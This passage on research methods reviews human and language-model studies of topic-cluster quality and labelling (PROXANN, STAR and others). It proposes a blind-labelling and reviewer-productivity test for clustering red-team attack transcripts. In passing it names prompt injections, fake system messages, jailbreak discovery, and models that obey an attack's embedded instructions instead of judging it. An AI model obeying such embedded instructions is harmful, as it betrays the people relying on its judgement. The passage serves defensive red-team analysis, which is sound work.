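An intrusion test shows that some members of a cluster belong together, but reviewers also need to know what to expect from the rest. Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025), in *PROXANN*, designed a test closer to this use. Each participant worked on one cluster in three steps:

1. Read seven documents and 15 keywords from the cluster, and write a label for the category they suggest.
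2. Rate seven other documents from 1 to 5 for how well they fit that category. These documents range from the cluster's strongest members to its weakest.
3. Rank the same seven documents by how well they represent the category.

If the cluster is meaningful, participants should agree with one another, and their ratings should follow the algorithm's own scores for membership.

The researchers used 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of US bills. They compared LDA, BERTopic and a neural topic model. For each method, they tested eight topics per dataset, with at least three usable participants per topic. The table gives the participants' agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

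| Documents | Method | Agreement on fit | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Correct categories | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia | LDA | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Wikipedia | Neural topic model | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Wikipedia | BERTopic | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Bills | LDA | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Bills | Neural topic model | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Bills | BERTopic | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The top row comes from a pilot with clusters built from Wikipedia's categories. It is the most useful row for anyone copying the design because it shows that people can do the task consistently when the clusters are good. Without it, low agreement could mean either bad clusters or confusing instructions.

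Language models then did the same three steps. For each document, the researchers checked whether the model or a randomly chosen person came closer to the other people's answers. The probability that GPT-4o was at least as close as the person was 56% on the Wikipedia ratings, 65% on the ratings of bills, and higher still on the rankings. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, it was only 22% and 30% on the ratings. Hoyle and colleagues conclude that the best models are statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator. However, their test gives the model a small allowance and compares it with only one annotator. One model can't replace several people, because their disagreement would reveal a bad cluster.

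The models were less convincing at deciding which clusters are best. Rankings of topic quality based on GPT-4o's answers had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.31 with rankings based on people's answers. One person's ranking did not match the others' much better, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.41. NPMI, a popular automatic score based on how often a topic's keywords occur together, had correlations between −0.18 and 0.01, so it is useless for ranking topics by quality.

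These findings may not apply to attack transcripts. Both datasets contain orderly texts that people naturally sort by subject, and none of the texts was written to hide its purpose or manipulate its reader. People saw at most 1,000 characters of each document and the models saw about 100 tokens, limits that would cut the decisive turn from many attacks. The models might also refuse to judge an attack, or follow its instructions instead of judging it.

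The drop in agreement from Wikipedia to bills is also a warning, because prompt injections, like bills, are a specialised subject for crowdworkers. A red team should use reviewers who know the material and expect better agreement on harm topics than on techniques. The design transfers well because nothing in it depends on the subject.

### Agreement on labels

Two published studies had people work independently on cluster labels, one of them on red-team data. In STAR, two reviewers each labeled the 20 clusters and disagreed on only two. A third reviewer examined those two, and all three then agreed on labels through discussion. One final label was about refusals combined with AI training, and the other was about the model being unable to respond. Both describe the model's reply at least in part, whereas most of the other labels name a harm topic. Reviewers who see whole dialogues may well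 disagree about which side of the conversation to label.

Agreement on 18 of 20 is encouraging, but a sample of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 97%. The reviewers wrote free text, so someone had to decide when two labels meant the same thing. Reviewers also agree more easily when labels are broad. One final label covers advice, script and text editing, and sexual content, which gives a reviewer little idea of what the cluster contains. The exercise didn't test whether the labels fit transcripts the reviewers hadn't read.

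*Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (Murray, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter task with a known chance level. Annotators saw a cluster's most prominent papers and journals and chose its label from four options, the correct one and three from random other clusters in the same field. Two of the paper's co-authors did this for 50 plant biology clusters that a language model had labeled. They chose the same label for 38 of them, or 76%. Two people guessing at random would agree 25% of the time, so the agreement corrected for chance is (0.76 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.68.

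The annotators chose the correct label 78% of the time in this field. If both were that accurate and erred independently, they would agree on about 62% of the clusters. They agreed more often than that, which suggests that some clusters confused them both, so it is worth examining individual failures as well as reporting the average.

| Field | Keyword labels, correct | Model-written labels, correct |
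|---|---|---|
| Plant biology | 70% | 78% |
| Oncology | 90% | 82% |
| Artificial intelligence | 92% | 90% |
| Psychology | 94% | 82% |

Keyword labels did better in three of the four fields, although annotators found them slower to use. The annotators often solved the task by matching a technical term in the label to a paper's title, without understanding the subject. A red team could make the same mistake with a keyword label that repeats a phrase from one template. The three wrong labels in this study were random, and labels from neighbouring clusters would have been much harder to reject.

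### When one model writes and judges the labels

Language models can do much of this work, but a model that checks its own labels may repeat its mistakes. If it mistakes a fake system message for role-play when it names a cluster, it will probably make the same mistake when it judges whether the members fit the name. The score is then high because the errors match. New transcripts don't solve this, since the model misreads those as well.

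In PROXANN, the same model writes a category and applies it. Using a judge model from a different developer would only partly fix this, because models trained on similar text can share misconceptions. The comparison with people makes the results credible, because the participants wrote their own labels and never saw the model's.

The better remedy is to have people check a sample of the judge model's decisions, including its rejections. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of a team's cluster assignments. Reviewers then check random samples of the accepted and rejected assignments without seeing the judge's verdicts, and find that 80% of the accepted ones and 30% of the rejected ones are correct. The estimated share of correct assignments is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, not 0.90. The team should repeat the check for rare techniques, because a judge that does well on common techniques may fail on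 rare ones.

Embedding-based scores can be circular in a similar way. In *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) collected human-written descriptions of research clusters from 100 published reviews. They assigned each paper to the description with the most similar embedding, then compared the result with clusters based on shared references. The median ARI was 0.05 for the human descriptions and 0.18 for a language model that had been given the clusters. But the people had described the clusters in their original reviews, not the newly computed ones used in the comparison. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez rightly say that their scores measure fidelity to a given structure, not insight.

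### A test for a red team

A red team can combine the best parts of these designs in a few days. For a first test, it is enough to use about 20 clusters of different sizes, a few families of transcripts known to share a technique, and, as in the test of naming models, five fake clusters of randomly chosen transcripts. The known families serve the same purpose as the correct Wikipedia categories.

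1. **Blind labelling.** Two reviewers separately read ten transcripts from each cluster, drawn from different attackers where possible. They don't see the existing name, the metadata or each other's work. Each writes a label for the technique or answers that there is no common theme.
2. **Assignment.** The reviewers exchange labels. Each then receives transcripts that neither has read, half from the cluster and half from its nearest neighbours, and assigns them using only the other's labels. "None of these" is always a permitted answer.
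3. **Agreement.** The team calculates how often the assignments match the clusters and how often the reviewers match each other, both corrected for chance and separately for each cluster.

Patterns of agreement help identify what to fix. If reviewers agree with each other but not with the algorithm, the cluster boundaries are probably wrong. If they agree on the known families but not on the other clusters, the problem is the clusters rather than the reviewers' instructions.

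Clusters that pass are worth having only if they also help reviewers find problems. To test this, the team splits the deduplicated collection into two halves that share no template family. Each reviewer spends two hours on one half with the clusters and two hours on the other half without them. Half of the reviewers start with the clusters, and the team varies which half of the collection comes with them. Both conditions include the same search tool and the same counts of copies, since otherwise the team could mistake the benefits of duplicate removal for benefits of the clusters. Someone who doesn't know which condition produced each finding then decides which findings are distinct problems and how serious they are.

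The main measure is the number of distinct problems each reviewer finds per hour. Suppose reviewers average six without clusters and eight with them, and the difference has a standard deviation of 3 across reviewers. With 12 reviewers, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.1 to 3.9. With four, it runs from about −2.8 to 6.8, so a small team can't learn much from one round and should combine results from several.

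The number of different problems the team finds matters as much as the average per reviewer, because clusters can lead reviewers to the same problems. Four reviewers using clusters might find eight problems each but only 14 different ones between them, while without clusters they might find six each and 18 between them. Planting some known rare attacks in both halves would also show what the reviewers miss. The comparison should also include the hours spent building and naming the clusters.

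No published study appears to have compared how many distinct problems reviewers find per hour in attack transcripts with and without clusters. *JailbreakHunter* (2024), on a similar subject, describes a visual tool with a cluster view for finding jailbreaks in large sets of chatbot conversations, and evaluates it through two case studies and interviews with nine experts. All nine found jailbreaks with the tool, but this doesn't show how many they would have found in the same time without the cluster view.

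The study with the closest design used summaries of US bills and 2,000 artificial science-fiction story summaries rather than attack transcripts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) had 120 people answer questions about a collection before and after using one of four topic tools. The questions required information from several documents. Answers generally improved with every tool. However, everyone also gained access to the documents and a search bar in the second round, and no group had these without topics, so the improvement can't be attributed to the topics.

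On the bills, LDA's groups matched the official categories better than TopicGPT's on all three automatic measures, but judges preferred the answers of people who had used TopicGPT. On the science fiction, TopicGPT produced only one broad topic with three subtopics, and its users lost that advantage. The best answers on both collections came from people who had built their own topics with a language model's suggestions, although they complained about the effort. A red team therefore has good reason to include a third condition in which reviewers can rename, split and merge the clusters as they read.
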